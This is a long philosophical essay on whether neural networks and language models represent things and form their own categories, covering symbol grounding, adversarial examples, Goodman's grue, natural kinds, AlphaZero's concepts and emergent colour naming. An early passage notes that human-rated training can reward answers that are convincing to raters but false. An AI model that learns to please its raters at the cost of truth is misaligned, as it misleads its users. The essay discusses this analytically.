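After training an assistant to predict text, developers usually train it further to be helpful, harmless and accurate. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted rankings. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model a function that concerns the world. Its immediate task is still to produce the next word, but it now also has the task of producing true statements. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about rashes, then its function is to carry information about rashes. The further training also changes the weights, so this function is a proper one in Butlin's sense. By Butlin's own premises, then, today's assistants fall in the same category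 as the medical chatbot.

But the people who rank the answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them share a misconception about rashes, training will favour the misconception. It is then unclear whether training selected the model for giving true answers or for giving answers that are either true or convincing to raters. This is the disjunction problem again, with false but convincing answers in place of the dusky horses. The developers' instructions help here, since they ask the raters for accuracy.

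The problem is smaller when a model's success can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by checking whether a program runs or crashes. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models that learn from images, language and a robot's movements together, so that training favours internal states that help the robot's actions succeed. There is good reason to say that a state that helps a robot grasp cups is about cups, even if nobody ever labelled it.

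Further training doesn't cover everything an assistant can discuss. It may include nothing about a rare skin disease that appeared in the initial training data, so the model's state for that disease might not have acquired a function in this way. Butlin's fifth premise could apply here, because the assistant uses the public name of the disease and accepts correction about it, much as Burge's patient does with arthritis.

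### The dictionary problem

A machine that borrows its words from people raises an older worry, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would look up one string of characters and find more strings to look up. They could learn a great deal about which characters go together without ever learning that some of them mean "cow". Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by rule, were in the same position, and that their symbols had meaning only for the people who read them.

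Harnad's remedy was to connect symbols to systems that recognise things by their sensory features, a job he expected neural networks to do well. The word "cow" would then get its meaning from something like the cow classifier. But the classifier also responds to dusky horses, so the word would have the same disjunction problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that linking a word to a sensory representation only links one representation to another, which leaves it unclear what either is about.

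Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with a thought experiment in which brain implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network would have rich connections between words and sensations, but it would still learn from records people had produced, as a language model does. They conclude that to refer to things, a system needs states that carry information about the world, perhaps indirectly, and a history that gave those states the function of doing so. They add that having senses or a body is neither necessary nor enough. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the link between representations and things is what matters but considers the problem unsolved.

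Relations among words can't supply that link alone, even when they mirror the structure of the world. Language models arrange colour words much as people arrange colours, but any structure matches many things. Llama's seven weekday states form a ring that fits the seven notes of a musical scale as well as it fits the days of the week. The states stand for days because the model learned them from text in which people wrote about days.

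Other replies to Harnad rely on the history of words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to answer in their place. Its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing, because it has only encountered the signals. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes how the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen respond to this kind of worry. They argue that the words in a language model's input are more than bare shapes because their long histories of use connect them to things. People also rely on such histories, for example when they talk about enriched uranium, which hardly anyone has been near.

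Harnad answers that people can learn about unseen things from words only because they have already connected enough other words to their own experience. Someone who has handled metal and felt heat can learn from a book what uranium is. A model trained only on text has no such experience to start from. This difference is real, and Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge it. But Harnad's argument is stronger as an account of what it takes to understand a word than of what the word refers to.

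The history of words also isn't enough by itself to make a classification correct or mistaken. Brandom's parrot learned "That's red" from English speakers, so its squawk has a history of reference too. Rhee accepts that models can inherit reference this way but objects that this doesn't explain how anything inside a model uses it. To explain that, we need to know which internal states carry the information and what training selected them to do.

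### Patterns that people can't see

A network sometimes makes what looks like an obvious mistake for a partly sound reason. If someone changes a photograph of a cow too slightly for people to notice, a classifier may label it "horse" with great confidence. Such a photograph is called an adversarial example. To see how this is possible, suppose a simplified classifier's score for "horse" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Increasing the pixels with positive weights by only 0.01 and decreasing the others by the same amount raises the score by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.

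Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples, which many researchers had regarded as bugs, result from patterns that really do predict the label. People can't make sense of these patterns, and small changes can destroy them. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures so that a network gave them the wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. A picture that looked like a cow might be labelled "horse", for example. The new network still did well on unaltered pictures, so the invisible changes must have contained something that also distinguishes real horses. When they removed such patterns from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

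This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues (2023) reason that if the invisible patterns were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. They conclude that the patterns aren't real features in that sense.

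Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), asks whether the patterns belong to the world or are artefacts of how networks process data. An artefact can be predictive too. Lens flare in a photograph is a good sign that the camera was pointing towards a bright light, although there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer had given to an adversarial image, so for some images, at least, the patterns aren't completely hidden from people.

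Cappelen and Dever ask whether a stop-sign detector is mistaken when small changes to a sign change its output. Saying that the detector misclassifies the sign assumes that its output means "stop sign", and a theory of content has to justify that assumption. The same question arises for the network that labels the altered cow "horse". In that case the labels and the designers' intentions provide a justification, since the output was supposed to depend on the animal, and so the network is wrong about the animal.

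A classifier that gives the wrong label may still have represented the pattern correctly. If an earlier layer represents the invisible pattern, and the pattern is there, that layer has made no error. The mistake comes in the step from the pattern to the label, as when someone sees real smoke and wrongly infers a fire. An adversarial bug is different because there is no predictive pattern for the earlier layer to represent correctly.

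Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that some of a network's states represent things for which people have no concept. Such a state wouldn't be mistaken just because it doesn't match "cow" or "horse", just as a thermometer isn't mistaken because its reading doesn't match the air pressure. Sometimes a network also doesn't need to agree with human perception. If a hospital wants to know which patients a drug will help, and a network picks them out by a pattern in their scans that no doctor can see, its classifications are wrong only if the drug doesn't help those patients.

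## Are some ways of drawing categories better than others?

A network can apply a category without mistakes even if the category is useless. For example, a classifier might correctly pick out every animal photographed on a Tuesday, but a farmer would learn nothing about the animals from it. Some categories seem better than others, but it is hard to say why.

There are far too many possible categories for a learner to try them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, gives the example of learning which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind each have two possible values, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. Each day can be in a group or out of it, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible groups. With forty yes-or-no features there would be about a trillion possible days, and a learner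 open to every possible group would have to see every day to know which ones belonged. Any practical learner therefore has to favour some groups before it sees any data.

Overall similarity can't determine which categories are better. Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that if every possible group counts equally, any two different things are exactly as alike as any other two. Any two of the 24 days share 2²² = 4,194,304 groups, whether they differ only in wind or in every feature. Two warm, sunny days are especially alike only if some features or groups count for more than others.

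### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that what we can learn from experience also depends on our categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives two of his examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does. But the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men are, although the two generalisations have the same form.

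Goodman's best-known example is an invented colour word, "grue", which depends on a cutoff date. Take 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Suppose a gemologist has examined 1,000 emeralds by the end of 2026 and found them all green. All 1,000 are also grue. If all emeralds are green, one that is first examined in 2031 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this. The ones nobody had examined would have been blue all along.)

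The 1,000 observations fit both hypotheses equally well, and so would a million more made before 2030. A green emerald in 2031 would refute this version of the grue hypothesis, but not a version with the cutoff in 2040. So past data alone can never rule out every such category. Goodman's problem about what to expect resembles the one Kripke raised with "quus" about what someone had meant.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "grue" mean green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise, and let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

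Goodman's own solution was to prefer the category that people have used more often in past predictions, which he called the better entrenched one. Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that this is inadequate. The solution describes how people choose, but people's past use of a word gives no obvious reason to expect emeralds to fit it.

Green also has an advantage over grue that doesn't depend on vocabulary. A machine can detect green with a colour sensor, but to detect grue it also needs to know when someone first examined the object. An image classifier that receives only pixels can't learn grue. This makes green simpler for any system built like that, although it doesn't explain why the colour of emeralds should follow the category that is simpler for the machine.

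### Natural kinds

Some categories may work because they match divisions that exist in nature. Philosophers call such categories natural kinds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the chemical elements as the standard example. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom can have a number in between, so nobody had to decide where to put the boundary. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, realists hold that categories like these support predictions because they track real similarities. For example, we can predict how one piece of copper will behave from how another did, because all copper atoms have the same basic structure. But if one man in a room is a third son, we can't predict that the others are too, because they have nothing in common that would make them third sons.

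Some philosophers think that a natural kind must have an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* reports that others apply this test and deny that most species, or even most elements, are natural kinds. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser condition, that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because certain causes keep them together. Birds tend to have feathers and beaks and to fly because they inherited these traits from common ancestors. A penguin doesn't fly, but it inherited feathers and a beak from the same ancestors, so it still belongs to the kind.

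Boyd's account gives a good reason to prefer green to grue. Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green whether or not anyone has observed them. But everything we know about chromium also comes from observations made before 2030, so a sceptic could invent a grue-like version of chemistry. Knowing about causes helps us choose between categories only if we already trust some predictions from past experience.

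Some classifications seem to be more natural than others, though conventionalists deny this, even for the classifications used in science. Chemists once took "phlogisticated air" to be a kind of gas and gave it up after Lavoisier's work. They would have had no reason to do so if kinds were only conventions. But natural kinds can't be the whole answer, because many useful categories, such as chairs and spam emails, reflect what people want.

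### Knowing one property from another

Yudkowsky's approach also covers such categories, because its only test is what a category lets someone infer. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), he imagines a space with a dimension for every property, in which each object is a point. It resembles a network's activation space, but its coordinates are the object's own properties rather than a network's responses to the object. Robins and sparrows would lie close together near the centre of the bird cluster, with penguins further out. A cluster can be obvious even if no property belongs to all its members and to nothing else.

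According to Yudkowsky's *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008), a cluster deserves a name when some of its members' properties predict others. Suppose that 100 animals live on an island, where 40 have feathers, 40 lay eggs and 36 do both. If the two properties were unrelated, only about 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 animals would have both. An animal with feathers has a 36/40 = 90% chance of laying eggs, while one without feathers has a chance of 4/60, or about 7%. On average, checking for feathers lowers the uncertainty about whether an animal lays eggs from 0.97 bits to 0.40.

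Yudkowsky invented the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. If 10% of people have green eyes, 50% have black hair and 5% have both, then the combination is as common as chance would make it, so neither trait predicts the other. The word could still be useful if wiggins shared another trait, such as a taste for ketchup. Yudkowsky says the word is a lie if they don't, because introducing a word implies that the group is worth distinguishing.

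Calling a word a "lie" because it groups unrelated properties seems too harsh. A reader of Yudkowsky's post on simple words imagined a vanadium collector who could carry only small rocks, and called small rocks that contain vanadium "spargs", although size and vanadium content were unrelated. One reply was that the rocks the collector carries home do have both properties unusually often, so the word predicts something. That is true, but the collector would have wanted the word before carrying anything home, as a short name for what to look for.

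The prediction account also can't exclude grue on its own, because grue fits every past observation. Yudkowsky adds that the boundary around a cluster should be simple, since otherwise a learner could draw a jagged line around whatever it had already seen. This requirement excludes grue only if we can say what makes a boundary simple without relying on our own vocabulary, which is the problem Goodman raised.

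### Different users, different lines

Whether a category is good for prediction depends on what someone wants to predict. Zack M. Davis's *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) illustrates this with a number chosen at random from 1 to 8. The best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even lowers the error only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half lowers it to 1.25. Both facts eliminate half the possibilities, but the second is much more useful for estimating the number's size.

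Odd and even may be the better division for someone delivering letters on a street with odd numbers on one side and even numbers on the other. Davis acknowledges in the discussion of the post that the result in the example depends entirely on the choice of feature. Once someone has chosen what to predict, the data determine which groups predict it well.

Davis's example of poison shows how much the right way to draw a category depends on who is using it. People put cyanide and hemlock in one category because both can kill them, but a chemist with no interest in people would have no reason to. The theobromine in chocolate is harmless to people in normal amounts but can kill a dog, so a vet and a doctor are right to draw the line in different places. Neither can draw it anywhere they like, though, because which substances kill dogs or people is a matter of fact.

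Evolution may have shaped perception in the same way. In *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, O'Connor (2014) uses game theory to model how organisms come to categorize their surroundings, and concludes that they group together states in which similar actions have similar results. On this view, an animal's categories reflect real structure, but only the structure that matters to its actions. O'Connor therefore considers both strong realism and strong antirealism about perceptual categories too simple.

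The philosopher John Dupré defends a similar position about science under the name promiscuous realism. He thinks the world has many real divisions that cut across one another, and that which divisions to use depends on our interests. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies, for example, while botanists put them outside the genus *Lilium*.

Whales and dolphins are a harder case, because many people think biologists discovered that they aren't fish. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* argues that scientists, except perhaps linguists, couldn't find out what a fish is. Davis's *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) grants that grouping dolphins with salmon and sharks may have been good enough for sailors, but argues that people have since learned of many respects in which dolphins belong with monkeys and horses.

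The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Biologists discovered that dolphins breathe air and feed their young on milk, and that shared ancestry explains this, but these discoveries don't require the word "fish" to follow ancestry. Davis's point matters more for a category that has to serve many purposes, some of them unforeseen, because ancestry predicts far more about an animal than the fact that it swims. His point would also matter more for an AI system that has to answer all kinds of questions.

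### Boundaries drawn for other reasons

Some people go further and say that we may choose a category's boundary for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as kindness or political advantage, much as diplomats choose a border between two countries. Davis argues mainly against this analogy. A border determines whose police and soldiers are in charge of a place, whereas a category works like a model that people use to infer what they haven't observed, so moving its boundary changes their predictions.

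Davis imagines a factory that receives blue eggs, which contain vanadium, and red cubes, which don't. A classifier labels each object for the other machines. Without the label, their estimates of an object's colour, shape and vanadium content have an average squared error of 13.63. A label based on the natural clusters lowers this to 1.38. Suppose the factory pays its supplier $2 for every object labelled a blue egg and $1 for every object labelled a red cube, and the engineer who runs the classifier secretly owns part of the supplier. The engineer widens the "blue egg" category and makes more money, but the labels now lower the error only to 4.12, and the factory wears out its drills on cubes.

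Davis argues that people usually choose a category that predicts badly because somebody benefits from other people's mistakes. People can also mislead themselves this way, for instance by redefining "funny" to include their own jokes. The new definition may cheer them up, but it won't make anyone laugh, and it makes them less likely to practise.

Davis argues that redrawing a category boundary can be functionally the same as lying, even when the new boundary is public and so might seem to deceive nobody. In Davis's example, a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. In one version the seller is lying, in a market where buyers know that a third of the bars sold as gold are silver. In the other, the seller openly uses "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, and 20 of the silver bars have them. The receipt, the metal and the buyer's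 expectations are the same in both versions.

This is true only for a buyer who has nothing but the receipt. A buyer who knows the rule and can read the serial numbers can work out which bars are silver, but knowing how often a seller lies doesn't reveal which bars the seller lied about. A reader of Davis's post similarly points out that if a friend announces that "book" will now also cover vegan chocolate bars, people still know roughly what to expect. They would know much less if the word covered books and a few unspecified other things.

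Another reader describes a harmless category that Davis's argument seems to rule out. Suppose a "neural fireplace" makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. If most people like it as much as a real one, they may ask architects for "a fireplace" and let them choose which kind. Davis accepts this, since both kinds are alike in the respect these customers care about, but objects to including the new device merely because its manufacturer is a friend who would otherwise be sad. The reader then asks why a friend's feelings can't be one of the things people care about. Davis replies that the friend presumably wants to sell a useful product, and that changing what the word covers can't make the product useful.

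The reader's argument in this last exchange is stronger, because people can knowingly accept worse predictions for a friend's sake without deceiving anyone. Davis's argument is a good reason to be suspicious when someone proposes a category that predicts badly, and to ask who gains from it, but it doesn't show that every such category is deceptive.

### Are categories only for communication?

A cruder boundary can be preferable because it makes communication easier. In *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021), Davis observes that a definition works best if it rests on a clear-cut feature, even when most of what people infer from the word comes from fuzzier regularities. People can then check that they are talking about the same thing. For example, a voting age of 18 is a rough guide to maturity, but everyone can apply it and get the same answer.

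The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen is tempted to make a stronger claim, that only communication requires explicit categories. He includes making an AI system comprehensible to people as a form of communication. A system that doesn't need to communicate could generalise by similarity alone, applying what it learns about one point in its representational space to nearby points. An animal that fell ill after eating a red berry could avoid other berries to the extent that they resembled it, without dividing berries into kinds.

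Categories can save effort inside a single system. Davis's factory scores colour and shape on eight levels each and records whether vanadium is present, which makes 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 combinations. A full table of their probabilities has 127 independent entries. A model that first assigns each object to one of three groups (blue eggs, red cubes and everything else) and then predicts each feature from the group has only 47. (Davis counts 57, including some that follow from the others.) This saving doesn't refute Hyvärinen, because a system that generalises by similarity doesn't need the full table either.

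Separate internal states would be stronger evidence against Hyvärinen if they appeared in a network that never exchanged labels with anyone. The seven weekday states in Llama don't qualify, because the model's input and output consist of words. The network that predicted video of a car in a valley used no words, and it represented the car's position as a continuous curve. But position is itself continuous, so that result doesn't support Hyvärinen much. He also notes that the answer depends on what counts as categorising. Harnad, who considers categorising central to thought, defines it very broadly.

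### Do capable learners converge?

If the world strongly favours certain categories, different learners should end up with the same ones. The researcher John Wentworth proposes this in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, the air in a tyre contains more molecules than anyone could track, but the pressure is almost all that matters to the driver. The hypothesis is that such short summaries usually exist, that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines would arrive at roughly the same ones.

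A reply to Davis's post applies the idea to trees. Someone who doesn't know what trees are like can learn about one tree by looking at another, but once they know everything that trees have in common, they learn nothing more about the next tree from the last one. The concept of a tree is a summary that contains all of this shared information and nothing unnecessary. The reply adds that no very similar summary works equally well, which, if true, would explain how people can learn what "tree" refers to from a few examples.

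The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the example of poison, where the right summary depends on whose health is at stake. Its defenders can reply that vets and doctors rely on the same chemistry and biology and differ only in how they use them. This is plausible for basic categories, but many everyday categories would still depend on the user's purposes.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as neural networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. They gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each item's nearest neighbours in one model with those in the other. The neighbours overlapped more when the language models were more capable. But the best score was only about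 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, and they leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. Two models could also place the same things close together and still draw category boundaries in different places.

Several results count against a simple version of the claim, in which better models come ever closer to human categories. Shani and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at matching human groups, and Studdiford and colleagues found that more capable models didn't always judge similarity more like people. Xu and colleagues found a close match in one large model, but that doesn't show that learners in general converge. Networks could also become more like one another without becoming more like people. For example, Ilyas and colleagues studied patterns that people can't see but that were useful to more than one network.

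Even strong agreement between models and people could come from the models' training data rather than the structure of the world. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and vision models learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take. Language models arrange colour words much as people arrange colours, but they learned from writers with human eyes, and a bird that sees ultraviolet might group the same surfaces differently. Language models also represent the months in a circle, which Karkada and colleagues traced in 2026 to how often the names of months occur together in text. Any model that learned those statistics would tend to form the same circle, even though the division of the year into twelve named months is a human convention.

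To separate the two explanations, researchers would need learners that don't share human data. They could train different kinds of network on measurements that no person had selected or labelled, such as continuous recordings from weather stations or the seabed, and compare the groups each network formed. If the groups matched one another and those used by human experts, shared human data would be a poor explanation for the match. The networks would still share any assumptions that their designers had all built in, so the result would be more convincing if the networks differed more in design.

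The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, not from human games. Some of its internal concepts still match ideas that chess players already had, which suggests that those ideas are useful because of the game itself. Others may have no human name. This is some evidence that separate learners partially converge on the same concepts. But chess has fixed rules and a single aim, so any two strong players have much the same things to predict, whereas a vet and a doctor have different things to predict.

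## What would count as an AI defining its own categories?

Some of AlphaZero's chess concepts may have no human name. If so, AlphaZero has categories that nobody gave it, but it doesn't follow that it has defined them. A system might do at least five things with a category of its own, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Group things without any labels to copy.
2. Draw a distinction that people had not drawn.
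3. Rely on that distinction in its decisions.
4. Pass the distinction on to others, who then use it.
5. State what belongs to the category, and revise the statement for a reason.

Grouping data is too easy to count as defining a category, since k-means returns groups even when the data have no natural clusters. Drawing a new distinction is almost as easy. The 24 kinds of day in the tennis example can form more than 16 million groups, and people have names for hardly any of them. A program that picked kinds of day at random would almost certainly produce a group nobody had thought of, but we could infer nothing more about a day from knowing that it belonged to that group.

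When a system relies on a distinction, the category affects what the system does. If a chess program plays differently in a certain kind of position, it can lose the game by misclassifying a position. That seems enough to call the category the program's own. But it would be odd to say the program has defined the category, just as a dog that treats some visitors as threats hasn't defined "threat".

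In the loose sense of "define", a community defines a category by settling into a shared way of using a word, as English speakers did with "chair" without anyone ever stating what a chair is. In the strict sense, someone defines a category by stating a condition for belonging to it.

The definition of a prime number is an example of a definition revised for a reason. Many mathematicians once counted 1 as prime. One reason to exclude it is that every whole number above 1 is then a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. If 1 were prime, 6 could be written as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. A stated condition is a definition even if its author never reconsiders it, but an author who can revise it for a reason like this also understands what the definition is for.

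### How researchers extracted AlphaZero's concepts

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They also assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with worse ones from the same search. If a concept explains the preference, the preferred line should contain more of it at every step. So they looked for a direction v such that

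v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at each step t, where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations for the preferred line and the worse one. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.) Many directions can pass this test, so they chose the one whose coordinates had the smallest total size, which tends to leave only a few units involved.

Suppose a layer has two units. The preferred line produces activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the worse line produces (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) passes because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step because 2 is less than 3.

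To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, the researchers used only positions in which two strong versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then discarded most of the resulting directions in two stages.

The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

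The second stage tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first stage. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first stage and 17 or 18 would survive both.

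The novelty test is weaker than it sounds, because both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network. It can show that human games rarely produce activations along a certain direction in that network. But human players may still have an idea that they seldom get to use, or that AlphaZero represents differently.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and the lines it had calculated, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

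| Grandmaster | Puzzles per round | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved about one time in sixteen.

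The bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. No grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student network had done, so the players may have picked up AlphaZero's general style of play and not the particular concepts. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The teaching seems to have failed entirely for one concept, giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. The study makes it likely that very strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but it gives little evidence of what they learned.

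It is also unclear whether the results are concepts or plans. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's position, then retreats the bishop to its natural square. In another, which Schut and colleagues assign to the same concept, it makes a quiet queen move that stops a knight from advancing and prepares to push a pawn in front of its own king. They describe the shared idea as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

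Chess players already know all these ingredients, and the researchers' analysis links the concept to the familiar ideas of space and recapture. The new part seems to be AlphaZero's judgement of when such ideas outweigh standard advice, such as keeping the king safe. That is more like a set of priorities than a new kind of position. Schut and colleagues distinguish concepts from plans, which they describe as deliberate sequences of moves motivated by one or more concepts. But they find the concepts only through the plans. The evidence for a concept would be stronger if AlphaZero also used the same direction for other purposes, such as recognising when its opponent could carry out the plan.

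The evidence that AlphaZero relies on the new directions is also indirect. Strengthening a direction in the network made AlphaZero better at puzzles on the matching theme, but the researchers tested this with human-labelled themes, not with the new concepts. AlphaZero must rely on something when it chooses moves that grandmasters miss, but it is less certain that it relies on the directions the researchers extracted.

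AlphaZero also didn't do the teaching. The researchers extracted the concepts, decided which to keep and chose the puzzles, while AlphaZero supplied the moves. It has probably drawn some new distinctions and uses them to play, but it hasn't defined them even in the loose sense.

### Networks that invent colour words

Networks that have to communicate can pass distinctions on without a researcher choosing the examples. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had pairs of networks play a game. The speaker saw one of 330 colour chips and sent the listener one of 1,024 words, none of which meant anything at the start. The listener then saw that chip and another, and had to pick the one the speaker had seen. The networks were trained only on their success in the game.

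The speaker had enough words to give every chip its own name, but the successful pairs settled on much simpler systems. The researchers measured complexity in bits. Eight words that divide the colours sharply and come up equally often, for example, have a complexity of 3 bits. In one version of the game, the most successful pair chose the right chip 98.8% of the time with a system of 2.68 bits. The simplest perfect system the researchers could build with a clustering algorithm needed 3.75 bits. The networks' systems were also efficient, meaning they were about as accurate as their complexity allowed. The same was true of the 108 human languages in the comparison.

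The simplicity depended on the speaker having to send one word at a time. When the speaker could send blends of words during training, the systems became more complex and eventually less efficient. This fits Hyvärinen's suggestion that explicit categories are needed for communication, although the experiment doesn't rule out other reasons for having them.

A colour naming system can be efficient without resembling a human one. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated systems by choosing central shades at random. These tended to be more efficient than human systems, yet 38% were quite unlike the system of any language in a survey of 110. Efficient communication therefore doesn't determine where most of the boundaries between colours go.

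Teaching newcomers seems to narrow the choice of systems. In the main experiment by Carlsson and colleagues, each new speaker learned from 300 examples produced by the previous generation's speaker, played the game with a new listener, then produced examples for the next generation. The process ran for up to 250 generations. The resulting systems were efficient and closer to human ones than the random systems were. Neither teaching alone nor the game alone produced this result as clearly.

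Other researchers have started from human words and watched them change. Networks in *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) first learned colour words from people and then played a similar game. Afterwards, they used some words, such as "gray", for unexpected colours. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, examined the shapes of the new categories. Human colour categories are typically convex, so if two shades are green, the shades between them are green too. To measure convexity, the researchers drew the smallest convex region around all the shades a word covered and calculated what fraction of the region the word filled. A word that covers 60 of the 100 shades in its region, for example, scores 0.6.

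After playing the game in pairs, the networks used words such as "green" for scattered patches of colour. They still understood each other well, so they had apparently developed conventions that worked only between the two partners. When one speaker had to communicate with 5 or 30 listeners, its categories became more convex.

These networks learned "green" from people and moved its boundary through use, although nobody told them where to put it. This counts as defining a category in the loose sense, at least when many listeners share the convention. But the networks can't discuss the convention. English speakers can't state a definition of "chair" either, but they can give reasons for or against calling a beanbag one.

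Agents built on language models can put their conventions into words. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), pairs of such agents had to agree on signals. In one run, an agent wrote the rule "Use color+shape as primary code; size only if needed." Its partner kept a list of whole messages instead, and still chose correctly 88% of the time. Most pairs ended up with lists like this rather than codes whose parts had their own meanings. The written rule only states how to signal familiar properties such as colour and shape. An agent that has only matched whole messages with meanings can't recombine their parts to describe something new.

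### New words for old categories

Researchers can also give a language model a new word and ask what it means. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words, or neologisms, to communicate about them. People are more likely to assume that something inside a network matches a human idea if it is labelled with a familiar word such as "sentiment" than if it is given a new one.

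Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a method for this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They added a new word and trained only its embedding (the vector that the model looks up for the word). For one word, each training example was a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer" and a short reply. These replies averaged 1.2 sentences, compared with 42.9 for Gemma's normal replies to such questions. Using the new word in the prompt closed 98% of the gap between those averages.

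The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" without using the trained word, Gemma's replies fell to an average of 15.8 sentences, which closes about 65% of the gap. The effect was even larger in another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it leads models to answer briefly but doesn't mean "brief" to people.

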